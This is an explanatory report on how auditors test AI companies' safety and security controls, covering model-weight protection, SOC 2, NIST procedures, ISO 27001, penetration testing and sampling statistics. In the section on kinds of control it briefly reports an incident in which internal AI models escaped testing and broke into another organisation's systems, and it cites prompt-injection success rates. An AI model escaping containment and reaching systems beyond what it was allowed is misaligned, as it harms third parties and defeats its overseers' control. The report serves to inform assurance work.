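# Assurance methods for AI safety and security controls

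## What it means to show that a control works

Assurance is justified confidence that a claim about a system or organisation is true, based on evidence that someone has examined against stated criteria. Financial auditors provide it to investors, and security auditors provide it to businesses that trust one another with data. AI developers now face growing demand for assurance, especially frontier developers, because they make claims that few outsiders can check. These companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, may claim that a chatbot will refuse to help with a biological weapon or that nobody can steal the model behind it.

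### A claim about model weights

Suppose an AI company states that only authorised staff can copy its model weights, the numbers set during training that determine what a model can do. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines without the company's protections. What would justify an outsider in believing the company's statement?

The company first needs a control that makes the statement true. A control is a technical or organisational measure meant to reduce a risk. In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that it had put more than 100 controls in place to protect its model weights. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* (ASL-3 is a tier of protection in the company's safety policy) describes a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights, and a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. The limit works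 because a large model's weights take up a lot of space. A thief must either move them slowly or cause a surge in traffic that security staff can spot and block.

From here on, "safeguard" means a control built into or around an AI model to prevent harmful use or behaviour. A classifier that screens requests for weapons advice is a safeguard. The two-person rule is a control but not a safeguard, because it has no effect on how the model behaves.

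The claim must also be worded precisely, so that it is clear who gives authorisation, whose staff are included and which thieves the control should stop. An auditor cannot judge evidence until these points are settled in criteria, the written requirements against which the auditor compares what the company has done. Without criteria, companies and their critics can argue for a long time while meaning different things. Late in 2025 Habryka argued, in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, that Anthropic was breaking its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Claude ran in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Habryka argued that a team with an executive's backing could get at the machines there and extract the weights.

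Much of the dispute was about who counted as an insider, and the claim could be true on one reading and false on another without anyone lying. The policy excluded "sophisticated insiders", and an Anthropic employee took that term to include people at the cloud companies who had authorised access to the weights. Habryka had understood it to mean Anthropic's own people. He estimated that the wider reading covered 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of 50 to 100, a figure the employee rejected. The employee also conceded that he didn't know why the policy defined the term by access to "systems that process model weights" when he had in mind access to the weights themselves. Anthropic has since replaced that policy.

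More exact criteria exist for weights. In a 2024 study for the research institute RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed five security levels. They distinguished 38 ways to attack the weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that a company at level 1 can fend off amateurs, one at level 3 can cope with cybercrime syndicates or insider threats, and level 5 is for a company that a state has made its priority target.

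A leading AI company's claim that only authorised staff can copy its weights may hold against criminals but not against a foreign intelligence service. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3 on that scale, according to Mehta (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*. The newspaper's sources were two people familiar with the matter, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, which would be weak evidence on its own. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, gave the same judgement under her own name. Anthropic had also acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders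 and against state hackers using advanced techniques.

### Existence, design and operation

Once an auditor has criteria, they look for evidence such as system settings, access logs, test results, meeting minutes, and interviews with the people who do the work. Which evidence matters depends on whether the auditor is asking if the control exists, if it is well designed, or if it operated over time.

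A written policy is weak evidence that the two-person rule exists. The storage system should reject a request with only one approval, so its settings are better evidence.

Design effectiveness means that the control would reduce the risk if it ran as described. The rule may cover the main storage system but not backup copies, or a single administrator may be able to switch it off. To find such weaknesses, an auditor has to trace every route to the weights and consider how a thief could use each one.

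Operating effectiveness is whether the control in fact ran as described over a period. Here the auditor needs records from the whole period, for instance a sample of occasions on which someone opened the weights, each with a second person's approval dated before the access. A demonstration on the day of the audit is no substitute. (Security auditors have standard procedures for all this, which the next section describes.)

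A control can exist and still fail to operate. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog rud.is, Anthropic's risk report that month disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier. Anyone who read a description of the classifier during those months would have had no reason to doubt it. A control can also operate as described but cover too little. For example, every entry in an access log can show two approvals while the backups are left unprotected.

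### Who does the checking

In a first-party assessment, the company checks itself. In a second-party assessment, someone with a direct stake checks the company, typically a customer inspecting a supplier before signing a contract. A third-party assessment comes from a body independent of both. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports over 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, but third-party firms make up a fairly small part of it.

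In a self-assessment, the company's own engineers can see everything, but they have reasons to judge it favourably. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders may be free of conflicts of interest and still see too little to judge the risk. The paper distinguishes verification, which is confirming whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which is measuring or analysing the properties of a system or organisation. Assessment covers both. An audit is a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines evidence to provide assurance.

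Auditors also state how confident they are, and in financial auditing and some other fields they offer one of two levels. Limited assurance takes less work, relies more on what the company's managers say, and ends in a negative statement that the auditor found nothing wrong. Reasonable assurance requires more direct evidence and supports a positive statement that the controls met the criteria. For the weights claim, a reviewer giving limited assurance might read the policy, interview the head of security and report no sign of a problem. To give reasonable assurance, the reviewer would have to test the rule and sample the logs. Neither level is a guarantee, though the public often supposes that an audit rules out fraud, a mismatch auditors call the expectations gap. Brundage and colleagues propose a finer scale of four AI Assurance Levels, which a later section covers.

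Four kinds of organisation take part in a mature system, and people often confuse them:

- A standard setter writes the criteria. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), for example, publishes a standard for managing information security.
- An auditor examines the evidence against those criteria.
- A certifier, which usually employs auditors, issues a statement that a product, organisation or management system meets the standard.
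- An accreditation body declares that a certifier or auditor is competent and impartial.

ISO does not certify companies, so a company that advertises an "ISO certificate" got it from a separate certifier, and it helps to know which one and who accredited it. An audit need not end in a certificate; a financial audit usually produces a signed opinion. Some bodies combine several roles. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created by law in 2002, sets standards for audits of public companies, registers and inspects the firms that perform them, and disciplines firms that break the rules.

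### The main kinds of AI control

Access to weights is only one of the things an AI company has to control. The table lists five main kinds.

| Kind of control | Typical measures | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Model safeguards | Training a model to refuse dangerous requests; classifiers that block harmful inputs and outputs | A user finds a wording that gets the forbidden help, or the classifier misses part of the traffic |
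| Monitoring | Logging and reviewing what users and models do, including models at work inside the company | A harmful act raises no alert, or nobody acts on the alert |
| Containment of tests | Isolated computing environments for trying out dangerous abilities | A model under test reaches another organisation's systems |
| Security of weights | Two-person authorisation; limits on outgoing data | Someone copies the weights without permission |
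| Release decisions | Required tests, thresholds, and named people who must sign off | A model goes out before the tests are done, or in spite of their results |

Each of these rows can hold many separate controls. For monitoring alone, Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Opus 4.6 has separate entries for automatic review of how staff use its coding tool, checks on proposed code changes, and security monitoring. Developers stack measures like this deliberately. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) call this strategy defence in depth, where each layer has holes and the hope is that the next layer catches what gets through.

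An incident is an event in which an AI system or a failed control caused harm or came close to it. A flaw is a weakness that could cause harm, whether or not it has yet done so. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes an incident that involved a flaw. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, reported that an attacker working without human direction had broken into its systems. Within days, OpenAI admitted that the attacker was its own models, which had escaped internal testing. The hole in the test environment was already a flaw before any model went through it.

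A weakness in one row of the table can undo a strong control in another. An auditor who examined only a company's public product might find good classifiers and careful monitoring of users, but would miss poorly guarded training servers. Someone who stole the model's weights from those servers could run it without the classifiers. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should look at the whole company. They note that at least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

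### Why publication does not settle such claims

Companies already publish a good deal of evidence, which helps, but they can publish only so much about the claims that matter most. A full account of who can reach the weights, by which route and past which alarms, would help a thief. When Habryka raised the matter of the cloud companies, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the ASL-3 protections extended to all its cloud environments and that he could say nothing about specific partnerships. Habryka accepted that there might be good reasons for the silence, but remained sceptical "given just your word". The exchange probably could not have gone much further. Anthropic's first risk report under its current policy, from February 2026, has an appendix on the security of weights, and the company has redacted the title of the appendix listed directly before it.

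Even the evidence a company can safely publish may mean little to most readers. A layperson cannot tell from a table of test results whether the testers tried hard enough, or whether the conditions resembled real use. According to Brundage and colleagues, public documents rarely give the exact conditions of an evaluation or reveal whether a company has softened or withheld bad results. Companies have a motive to do either, because the people who decide whether a model is safe to release work for a business that gains from releasing it soon.

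The alternative is for an independent expert to examine the confidential evidence and publish a conclusion. Companies already show their accounts to financial auditors and pay penetration testers to try to break into their networks. There is some sign that this works for AI. British and American government institutes tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. This is decent evidence that outsiders find flaws that insiders miss, but weaker evidence that an outsider's favourable conclusion deserves trust. Some of the authors who argue for outside assessment also work for organisations that carry it out, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in its adoption.

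Even with outside verification, the public must trust a reviewer whose evidence it cannot see, so it matters a great deal who picks the reviewer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers how the company selects external reviewers of its risk reports and what access they get. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, request such reviews and approve the reviewers.

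### Two differences from ordinary software

Most of this vocabulary comes from fields where a control behaves the same way each time. A login system that rejects a wrong password will reject it again tomorrow. AI models are probabilistic, and a model may refuse a request but comply when the user resends or slightly rewords it. A safeguard therefore has a failure rate, and a single refusal during an audit is weak evidence that the safeguard works.

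The rate also has to account for repeated attempts. Bengio and colleagues report that, for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025, attackers using prompt injection (inputs designed to get round a model's safeguards) succeeded about half the time when they had ten tries. If each try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be only about 7%, but an attacker with fifty tries would almost always succeed. This arithmetic is a rough guide at best, because real attackers learn from each refusal. A claim that a safeguard "blocks" something means little unless it states how many tries the attacker had and how skilled they were.

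AI systems also change often, in ways that outsiders cannot see. A company can change what a system does without changing the model, by rewriting its standing instructions, loosening a filter, connecting it to a new tool or sending some users to a different model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift, and warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Change affects ordinary controls too. The day Habryka published his complaint about Anthropic's weights, the company announced that Microsoft would also host Claude, which meant a new set of buildings, machines and staff. Anyone who had verified the day before that only authorised people could copy the weights would have had to check again.

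## How cybersecurity auditors test a control

Over decades of checking other people's controls, security auditors have settled on a handful of methods. These differ mainly in what the auditor examines: a single control, a company's records over a year, its overall management of security, a product in a laboratory, or what happens during an attack. The methods were designed for banks, government agencies and software suppliers, but they carry over almost entirely to a server that holds model weights.

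### Examine, interview, test

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for federal agencies. A companion volume, SP 800-53A, gives assessors a procedure for checking each control. The assessor breaks the text of the control into "determination statements", short claims that evidence can support or contradict. For each claim, the assessor then chooses among three methods.

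NIST's *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (2014) defines three methods for assessing a control. Examining means reading or watching something, such as a policy, a design document, a system's settings or a member of staff making a backup. Interviewing means talking to the people involved. Testing means running a mechanism or process under specified conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do. NIST replaced that edition with *SP 800-53A Rev. 5* in 2022 and amended the procedures again in August 2025. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) sets out the same three methods for contractors who hold sensitive government information.

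Each method has three levels, which NIST calls basic, focused and comprehensive. In basic testing, the assessor knows nothing about how the mechanism works inside. In focused testing they have some of the design, and in comprehensive testing they have detailed designs and the source code. Basic assessments cover a representative sample, focused ones add especially important items, and comprehensive ones cover those items and a larger sample. NIST's *Assessment Cases Overview*, which explains a set of worked examples for assessors, also defines the verbs they use. To "review" a document is to look for required content and obvious errors, while to "analyze" it is to go through it thoroughly enough to judge whether it is correct and complete.

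These grades limit what the assessor may conclude. After basic work, the assessor can conclude that a control is in place and "free of obvious errors". Concluding that it operates as intended "on an ongoing and consistent basis", in NIST's wording, requires comprehensive work. A reader told that an assessor "tested" a control therefore also needs to know the grade of the work.

Finally, the assessor marks each claim "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". According to Ross and Pillitteri, "other than satisfied" can also mean that the assessor couldn't get enough information to decide. This is a good rule because otherwise a company could improve its results by withholding records.

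The weakness of these assessments is their flexibility. The organisation under assessment confers with the assessors and directs what types of things they examine, how many, and even which specific ones. Ross and Pillitteri set no expected number of methods or items. NIST has reasons for this flexibility. In the announcement of a draft revision, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), NIST said that assessments "are not about checklists, simple pass/fail results" or paperwork. An agency that wants to understand its own risks benefits from directing the work to the areas it is worried about. An outsider who has to rely on the result benefits much less, since two findings of "satisfied" may rest on very different amounts of work.

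### SOC 2 reports

Most private companies that handle other businesses' data are audited through SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls), a type of report defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The company hires an accounting firm and writes a description of its system. Its managers sign an assertion that the description is fair and the controls are sound. The accountants examine the evidence and give their opinion, and customers read the report, usually under a confidentiality agreement.

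The SOC 2 criteria fall into five categories. Security is required, and the company chooses whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy, according to *SOC 2 Report Examples*, a guide from the compliance vendor Scytale. The criteria are general, and the company writes its own controls to meet them.

A Type 1 report covers a single date. According to the accounting firm Keiter's *What you need to know about the auditor opinion in SOC 2*, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and the controls are suitably designed. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also assesses whether the controls worked effectively over a period, commonly between three months and a year, and lists the tests and their results. A company new to SOC 2 often gets a Type 1 report early because it doesn't yet have a year of records, but this gives customers much weaker evidence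 than a Type 2 report.

Auditors test how a control operates by reading documents, watching people work, taking samples and re-performing procedures, according to *SOC 2 Type 2 Report Example* (2026), a specimen report from the security consultancy Bright Defense. Re-performing means carrying out the control independently and comparing the result with the company's. Auditors use professional judgement to set sample sizes. Firms commonly check about 25 instances of a daily control and two of a quarterly one.

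An instance in which the control did not run as described is an exception. The auditor lists exceptions beside the tests, then decides how much they matter for the opinion:

- An unqualified or "clean" opinion means that the controls met the criteria.
- A qualified opinion means that they did so except in respects that the auditor names.
- An adverse opinion means that they failed in important ways.
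- A disclaimer means that the auditor could not reach an opinion, for example because something limited the scope of their work.

The compliance vendor Strike Graph notes that an auditor can still give a clean opinion after finding exceptions if the auditor thinks the company has dealt with the resulting risks. The opinion is sometimes the only part of the report anyone reads, according to *What Does a SOC 2 Report Look Like?*, a guide by another vendor, Centraleyes. The test results further back are usually more informative. Readers also depend on the auditor having actually done the tests. The later section on auditors' competence discusses this problem.

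Even a well-made Type 2 report covers a period that has already ended by the time it reaches a customer. Bright Defense's sample report includes the usual warning that its conclusions apply only to that period, because changes in the business or its technology may make a good control inadequate.

### A worked example: who may reach the weights

Suppose an AI developer keeps its model weights in a storage system that 140 accounts can read. The accounts belong to researchers, contractors, and programs that load the model to serve customers. People change teams or leave, so some accounts keep access they no longer need. The company therefore reviews the list of accounts every quarter. This interval is realistic, since FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for approving cloud services, requires quarterly reviews of privileged accounts and yearly reviews of the rest, according to a copy of the rule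 in Cloudaware's *AC-2 Account Management (L)(M)(H)*.

Under the company's written procedure, a script lists every account that can read the weights, the head of infrastructure marks each one "keep" or "remove", and an administrator removes the rejected accounts within two working days. An auditor arrives in January to examine the past calendar year.

Ross and Pillitteri list determination statements for a control like this one. The auditor must determine whether the company has defined how often to review privileges, whether it reviews them that often to check that people still need them, and whether it removes or reassigns them where necessary.

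The auditor asks for the procedure, the four signed reviews, the tickets that record removals, and the script's code. They also ask for two lists that the review team did not help produce: the storage system's record of permissions and the personnel department's list of everyone who left or changed jobs during the year.

The auditor then interviews the head of infrastructure, the administrator and a security engineer. The questions should be concrete, such as how the head of infrastructure knows whether a researcher on another team still needs access, when they last refused someone, and who reviews their own account. If the head of infrastructure claims to consult the team leaders, but two team leaders can't remember any such conversation, the auditor has found a possible problem that the signed reviews would not have shown.

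The auditor can then judge the design by running the script and comparing its output with the storage system's record. Keiter describes a badly programmed query that produces a user list without the vendors who have access. That control's design fails because staff could follow it perfectly and still never review the vendors. The equivalent here would be a script that lists employees but omits contractors or the cloud provider's engineers, the group at the centre of the dispute over Anthropic's security policy. The auditor can also run a live test by having the administrator create a dummy account with permission to read the weights. The auditor checks that the script lists the account, has the head of infrastructure reject it, and tries to log in after the deadline.

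If the list is complete, the reviewer knows the staff, and the dummy account stops working on time, the control passes the design test.

To judge how the control operated during the year, the auditor reads all four reviews, although many firms would read two. If the company had skipped one of the four, a random choice of two would miss the gap half the time. All four exist, and together they contain 60 decisions to remove an account. The auditor draws 25 of these decisions at random, rather than drawing from the removal tickets, because a decision that everybody forgot would have no ticket. For each one, the auditor compares the date of the decision with the date the permission ended according to the storage system's log. A closed ticket is poor evidence because someone can close it without removing anything.

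The administrator met the deadline in 22 cases. Two researchers kept their access for seven weeks because the administrator was on leave and had no deputy. One contractor, whose project ended in May, could still read the weights in January.

So the control passed on design and failed on operation. Under SP 800-53A, the auditor would mark the claims about frequency and reviews "satisfied" and the claim about removal "other than satisfied". In a SOC 2 Type 2 report, they would list three exceptions and look for another control that compensates for them. If the storage system also enforces a two-person rule, the auditor might still give a clean opinion. Either way, they should check the access logs for those three accounts. A Type 1 report would have described the same well-designed control but none of these failures.

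### What a clean sample supports

Suppose instead that all 25 removals had been on time. How often could the control still be failing?

Call the true failure rate p. The chance that one randomly chosen removal was on time is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them all were is (1 − p)^n. The auditor looks for the failure rate at which a clean sample would be a 5% fluke, so they set (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and solve for p:

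p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n items with no failures. For 25 items it is 11.3%. If the control failed more often than that, a sample of 25 would have no failures less than one time in twenty. For large samples the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

| Items sampled, no failures | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Approximation 3/n |
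|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 25 | 11.3% | 12% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

These limits are high. An auditor who tests the customary 25 items and finds no failures still can't rule out that the control fails one time in ten. Getting the limit below 1% takes 299 items with no failures. That may be good enough for expense claims, but a single failure in a control that protects model weights might be enough for a thief to steal them.

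The formula rests on two assumptions. The first is random sampling, which means that every item in the period had the same chance of selection. The formula doesn't apply if the company chose the 25 items, or if the auditor took the most recent ones because they were easiest to find. Items that an auditor picks because they look important, as NIST's focused level requires, are often the best way to find a fault, but they don't count toward n because they weren't chosen at random.

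The other assumption is that the sampled items are independent, meaning that whether one failed does not affect the chance that the next one did. In practice, control failures tend to cluster. In the example, two of the late removals happened because one person was on holiday. Sampling randomly across the year handles this reasonably well, but 25 removals made by the same administrator on one afternoon in March are closer to one observation than to 25, and they provide almost no evidence about whether the control worked in August.

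The formula also treats the number of items as unlimited. An auditor who draws 25 of only 60 items without replacement has seen a large share of the total and can make a slightly stronger claim. The exact calculation gives a limit of five late removals out of 60, or 8.3%, which still means that up to five accounts might have been open after someone decided to close them.

### Certifying how a company manages security

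ISO/IEC 27001 is a management-system standard, so it sets requirements for how an organisation runs its security, not for how well any particular control works. The organisation first defines a scope, which is the part of the business that the system covers. It then assesses the risks within that scope and chooses controls to deal with them. The 2022 edition has a reference list of 93 controls, including reviewing and removing access rights. The organisation must write a Statement of Applicability that records which of these controls it uses and justifies leaving out the others.

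A certifier then audits in two stages. In the first, its auditors read the documents and judge whether the company is ready. In the second, they interview staff and sample records to see whether people do what the documents describe. They write up shortcomings as minor or major nonconformities, and the company must correct the major ones before it gets a certificate. The certificate lasts three years, and the auditors come back at least once a year to check part of the system.

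These auditors would judge the access review rather differently. They would check whether the company noticed the late removals itself, found out why they happened and acted on what it found. A company that discovered the problem in September and appointed a deputy administrator would do fairly well. This approach makes sense because every company has failures, and outsiders want to know which ones learn from them. But a company can manage security in an orderly way and still accept a level of risk that its customers would not, if it has assessed the risk and its managers have approved it.

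The certificate itself is also thin. It shows the company's name, the scope, the standard and the dates, but no tests and no exceptions, so a customer learns less from it than from a SOC 2 Type 2 report. An AI company could hold a valid certificate for the platform that serves its customers while its training clusters lie outside the scope. A customer should at least ask for the scope and the Statement of Applicability. (AI has a management-system standard of its own, which a later section covers.)

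### Evaluating a product

An evaluator can also examine a product in detail before anyone installs it. Evaluators have graded products this way since 1983, when the US Department of Defense published its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. The grades ran from D, for minimal protection, to A1, which required the maker to supply a formal specification of the design and mathematical arguments that it was secure. Higher grades required more security features and better evidence that they worked.

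Its main successor is the Common Criteria, an international standard that merged American, Canadian and European schemes in the 1990s. The maker writes a "security target", a document that describes the product, the threats it should resist, the assumed conditions of use and the functions that protect it. A licensed laboratory checks the product against this document, and a national authority reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. At the lowest of the seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, the laboratory mostly tests whether the functions behave as the manuals describe. At level 4 it also looks at source code, and at level 7 the maker must present a formally verified design.

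A level measures how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product, although people often read it as a grade of security. The security target lists what the laboratory looked for. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate in 2002, against a set of requirements meant for "an assumed non-hostile and well-managed user community". Even if the certificate was accurate, it was little help to anyone planning to connect the machine to the internet.

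FIPS 140, a US federal standard, covers only cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and protects the keys. An accredited laboratory checks the module's outputs against known correct answers, examines its design and, for hardware, tests its physical defences. NIST and its Canadian counterpart then validate the results. The standard has four levels. A hardware module must show evidence of any tampering, such as a broken seal, at level 2 and must also withstand abnormal voltages and temperatures at level 4. An AI developer might keep the keys to its encrypted weights in such a module. Validation would be good evidence that nobody can extract the keys, but not that only authorised people can use the module to decrypt the weights.

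Laboratories can dig deeper than company auditors because many buyers share the benefit of each examination. Ross and Pillitteri observe that a single evaluated product may end up in hundreds of thousands of systems. The buyers also share the consequences of any mistake. In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their colleagues found that a software library from the chipmaker Infineon generated weak encryption keys, which let an attacker work out the private key from the public one. Devices with that library had passed both Common Criteria and FIPS 140 evaluations. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

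A certificate also applies to a particular version of a product in a particular configuration. A later section covers how much the maker may change before the product needs another evaluation.

### Attacking the system

A penetration tester starts from the attacker's goal, whereas the methods described so far start from a list of things that ought to be true. The tester gets the documents and tools that a certain class of attacker would probably have, agrees on rules with the system's owner, and tries to break in.

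NIST cautions that the result of such a test reflects the work of particular testers at a particular time. It suggests that organisations use the test to understand a system, find weaknesses and gauge how much effort a break-in would take, rather than to verify security. A successful break-in is conclusive evidence that the system can be breached, but a failed attempt shows the owner only that this tester did not find a way in with the time available.

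An ordinary penetration test also tends to cover one system in isolation. Threat-led testing arose because financial regulators wanted to know whether a whole bank, including its staff, suppliers and procedures, could withstand a capable attacker. The Bank of England's programme, CBEST, had its tenth anniversary in 2024, according to the Bank's *2024 CBEST Thematic* (2024). The European Central Bank (ECB) has a similar framework, and its *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) describes the process in detail.

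A threat intelligence firm first studies who might attack the bank and what they could find out about it, such as leaked passwords, technical weak spots or careless posts by employees. The firm uses this research to develop attack scenarios, and the bank selects at least three. Together, these must threaten the availability of a service, the integrity of data and the confidentiality of information. One scenario can involve techniques that nobody has yet seen in use. A red team, meaning testers who play the attacker, then spends at least twelve weeks attacking the bank's live systems and trying to capture agreed targets, or "flags". Only a small control team inside the bank knows about the test, so it also checks whether the staff who defend the network notice the attack.

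If the red team gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as a login to the internal network, and record that it did so. This lets the red team test inner defences that it would otherwise not reach. The ECB points out that real attackers may have months to prepare and face no legal or ethical limits, so a leg-up can stand in for knowledge that a patient attacker would have obtained anyway.

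The bank gets an account of its strengths and weaknesses, not a pass or fail, and has to plan repairs. The tests are expensive and could crash a live system, so the ECB expects them only about once every three years. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires significant financial institutions to do them at least that often, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

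The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments of banks, insurers and similar firms, in which red teams used 469 tactics successfully. That figure counts only successes, so it does not give a failure rate. The weaknesses were mostly basic. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and open file shares, help desks did not check who was calling, and administrators' accounts had wider access than they needed. The regulators suggested, among other things, reviewing access rights regularly. The firms had also graded their own handling of threat intelligence, and their scores exceeded their targets in every area. The grades and the attacks measured different things, but I think the attacks are more informative.

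Technology companies also run attacks like these on themselves. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* (Grzelak, Olive and Pande, 2025) describes how Google combines red teaming with threat intelligence, vulnerability tracking and intrusion detection to check the controls around its AI systems. To test the store of weights, a red team could try to move a dummy file the same size as the weights out of the building.

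### What the methods miss

An auditor can do everything right and still examine the wrong systems, because the company writes the system description for SOC 2, the scope for ISO/IEC 27001 and the security target for the Common Criteria. In the worked example, the auditor looked at one storage system, and the quarterly review covers neither the backups nor any copies on the machines that serve customers. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system by only part of it. A partial remedy is to require the company to list every place where the weights exist, and to search for others, before anyone agrees on the scope.

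The company often helps set the criteria as well, because NIST's procedures leave some values blank for it to fill in. For example, Ross and Pillitteri have the assessor check that the company reviews privileges at a set frequency, which the company may have chosen. A company that chose once every three years, and kept to it, would pass that check. FedRAMP prevents this by filling in the blank with "quarterly". Brundage and colleagues want auditors of AI companies to be able to define criteria themselves instead of validating those the company has selected. That would stop companies from setting themselves easy tests, but results would be harder to compare if every auditor chose different criteria. Where people can agree on a number, it seems better for a standard setter to fix it, as FedRAMP does.

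The sampling formula gives a limit on the share of removals that went wrong, which is useful to a manager. But attackers don't choose accounts at random, and they need only one login that still works. They may read professional profiles online to find a contractor whose project ended in May and whose access was never removed. A 4% failure rate is a nuisance if the affected accounts are all harmless, but if one is exposed, an attacker could use it to steal the company's model. Auditors began sampling when they had to pull paper files out of cabinets. A short script could now compare all 60 decisions with the storage system's log in a few seconds, so there is little excuse for checking only 25 when the control protects model weights.

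## Whether audited controls reduce breaches

A control can run perfectly all year without preventing any harm. For example, an administrator may remove every old account on time while attackers get in through an unpatched server. To find out which controls reduce harm, researchers must compare what organisations do with what later happens to them. Woods and Böhme reviewed such research in *SoK* (2021) and concluded that nobody could yet say which security measures work. The evidence has improved since then, but most of it is about controls in general and very little is about audits.

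### Which controls go with fewer incidents

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024), a review in the Journal of Cyber Policy, got further by adding industry reports to the academic studies. Insurers and security companies have private records of incidents and losses that academics rarely see. The review included only studies that used data from real systems exposed to real attackers, tested security controls or procedures, and measured an outcome that mattered to the organisation as a whole. Eighteen studies qualified, eleven from industry and seven from academia. They contained 128 variables, each with an estimate of its relationship to security outcomes. The studies measured things too differently for their results to be meaningfully averaged, so Woods and Seymour looked for controls that repeatedly ranked near the top.

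Managing the attack surface, meaning everything an outsider can reach and try to break into, came first. A company can shrink its attack surface by closing unused network ports, switching off risky services and simplifying its systems, but some of it comes with the company's size and can't be removed. In a study of web hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

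The largest single figure comes from *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan. Its analysts divided the probability of an insurance claim among firms without a control by the probability among firms with it. The ratio was 5.58 for "hardening", which means enforcing secure settings across a firm's systems, and no other control scored above 2.92. But 96% of the firms already had hardening, according to Stransky's presentation of the results, *Quantifying the cost of cyber risk*. The comparison therefore depends on the remaining 4%, which probably lacked many other protections too.

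How quickly a firm installs security patches came second. The insurer Coalition found that policyholders with even one unresolved critical vulnerability were 33% more likely to make a claim. Those running software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to do so.

Multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone app, appears more effective when researchers count accounts than when they count firms. A study of Microsoft accounts found that MFA cut the risk of compromise by 99%. Marsh counted firms, and of the eleven controls it tested, MFA had the weakest association with claims, with a ratio of 1.44. One possible reason is uneven deployment, since a firm can protect 990 of its 1,000 accounts and lose its data through one of the other ten. Marsh's clients may also be large organisations that face more capable attackers.

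Woods and Seymour conclude that how a firm implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. The two top-ranked measures are both continuous maintenance work rather than one-time purchases. An auditor therefore learns much more by finding out which accounts lack MFA than by confirming that the firm has it.

The ranking covers some controls poorly, because researchers mostly study what they can scan from outside. Only two of the eighteen studies covered identity and access management, which includes the quarterly access review in the previous section. Control of administrators' privileges ranked second in Marsh's figures, while identity and access management ranked twelfth in IBM's list of factors that lower the cost of a breach. There is reason for some caution because Woods and Seymour both worked at Coalition, whose claims report is one of the studies, though their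 main finding doesn't favour anyone's product.

### The selection problem

Most of these results are correlations, and in security, even controls that prevent breaches can easily correlate with more of them. Firms tend to buy more protection after a break-in, so a researcher who surveys them later will find the victims well protected. Firms that attract attackers also invest more in security from the start. Banks, for example, have some of the best controls and still suffer many incidents.

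Hajizada, Itzhaki and colleagues (2026) measured the first of these effects in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*. They matched each of 102 American organisations that had disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with a firm of similar size in the same industry that had not. In 2018, before the attacks, the future victims had an average of 2.43 security products and the other firms had 2.46. By 2022 the victims had 6.51 and the others 5.11. The 2022 difference in the number of products was not statistically significant, but the victims' products also covered more kinds of security work, and that difference was significant. A comparison using only the 2022 data could therefore wrongly suggest that having more security products makes a ransomware attack more likely.

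The 2018 figures are also mildly discouraging, since firms that avoided a breach had no more of these products than firms that were breached. However, the database lists only which products a firm has installed, not how well it runs them.

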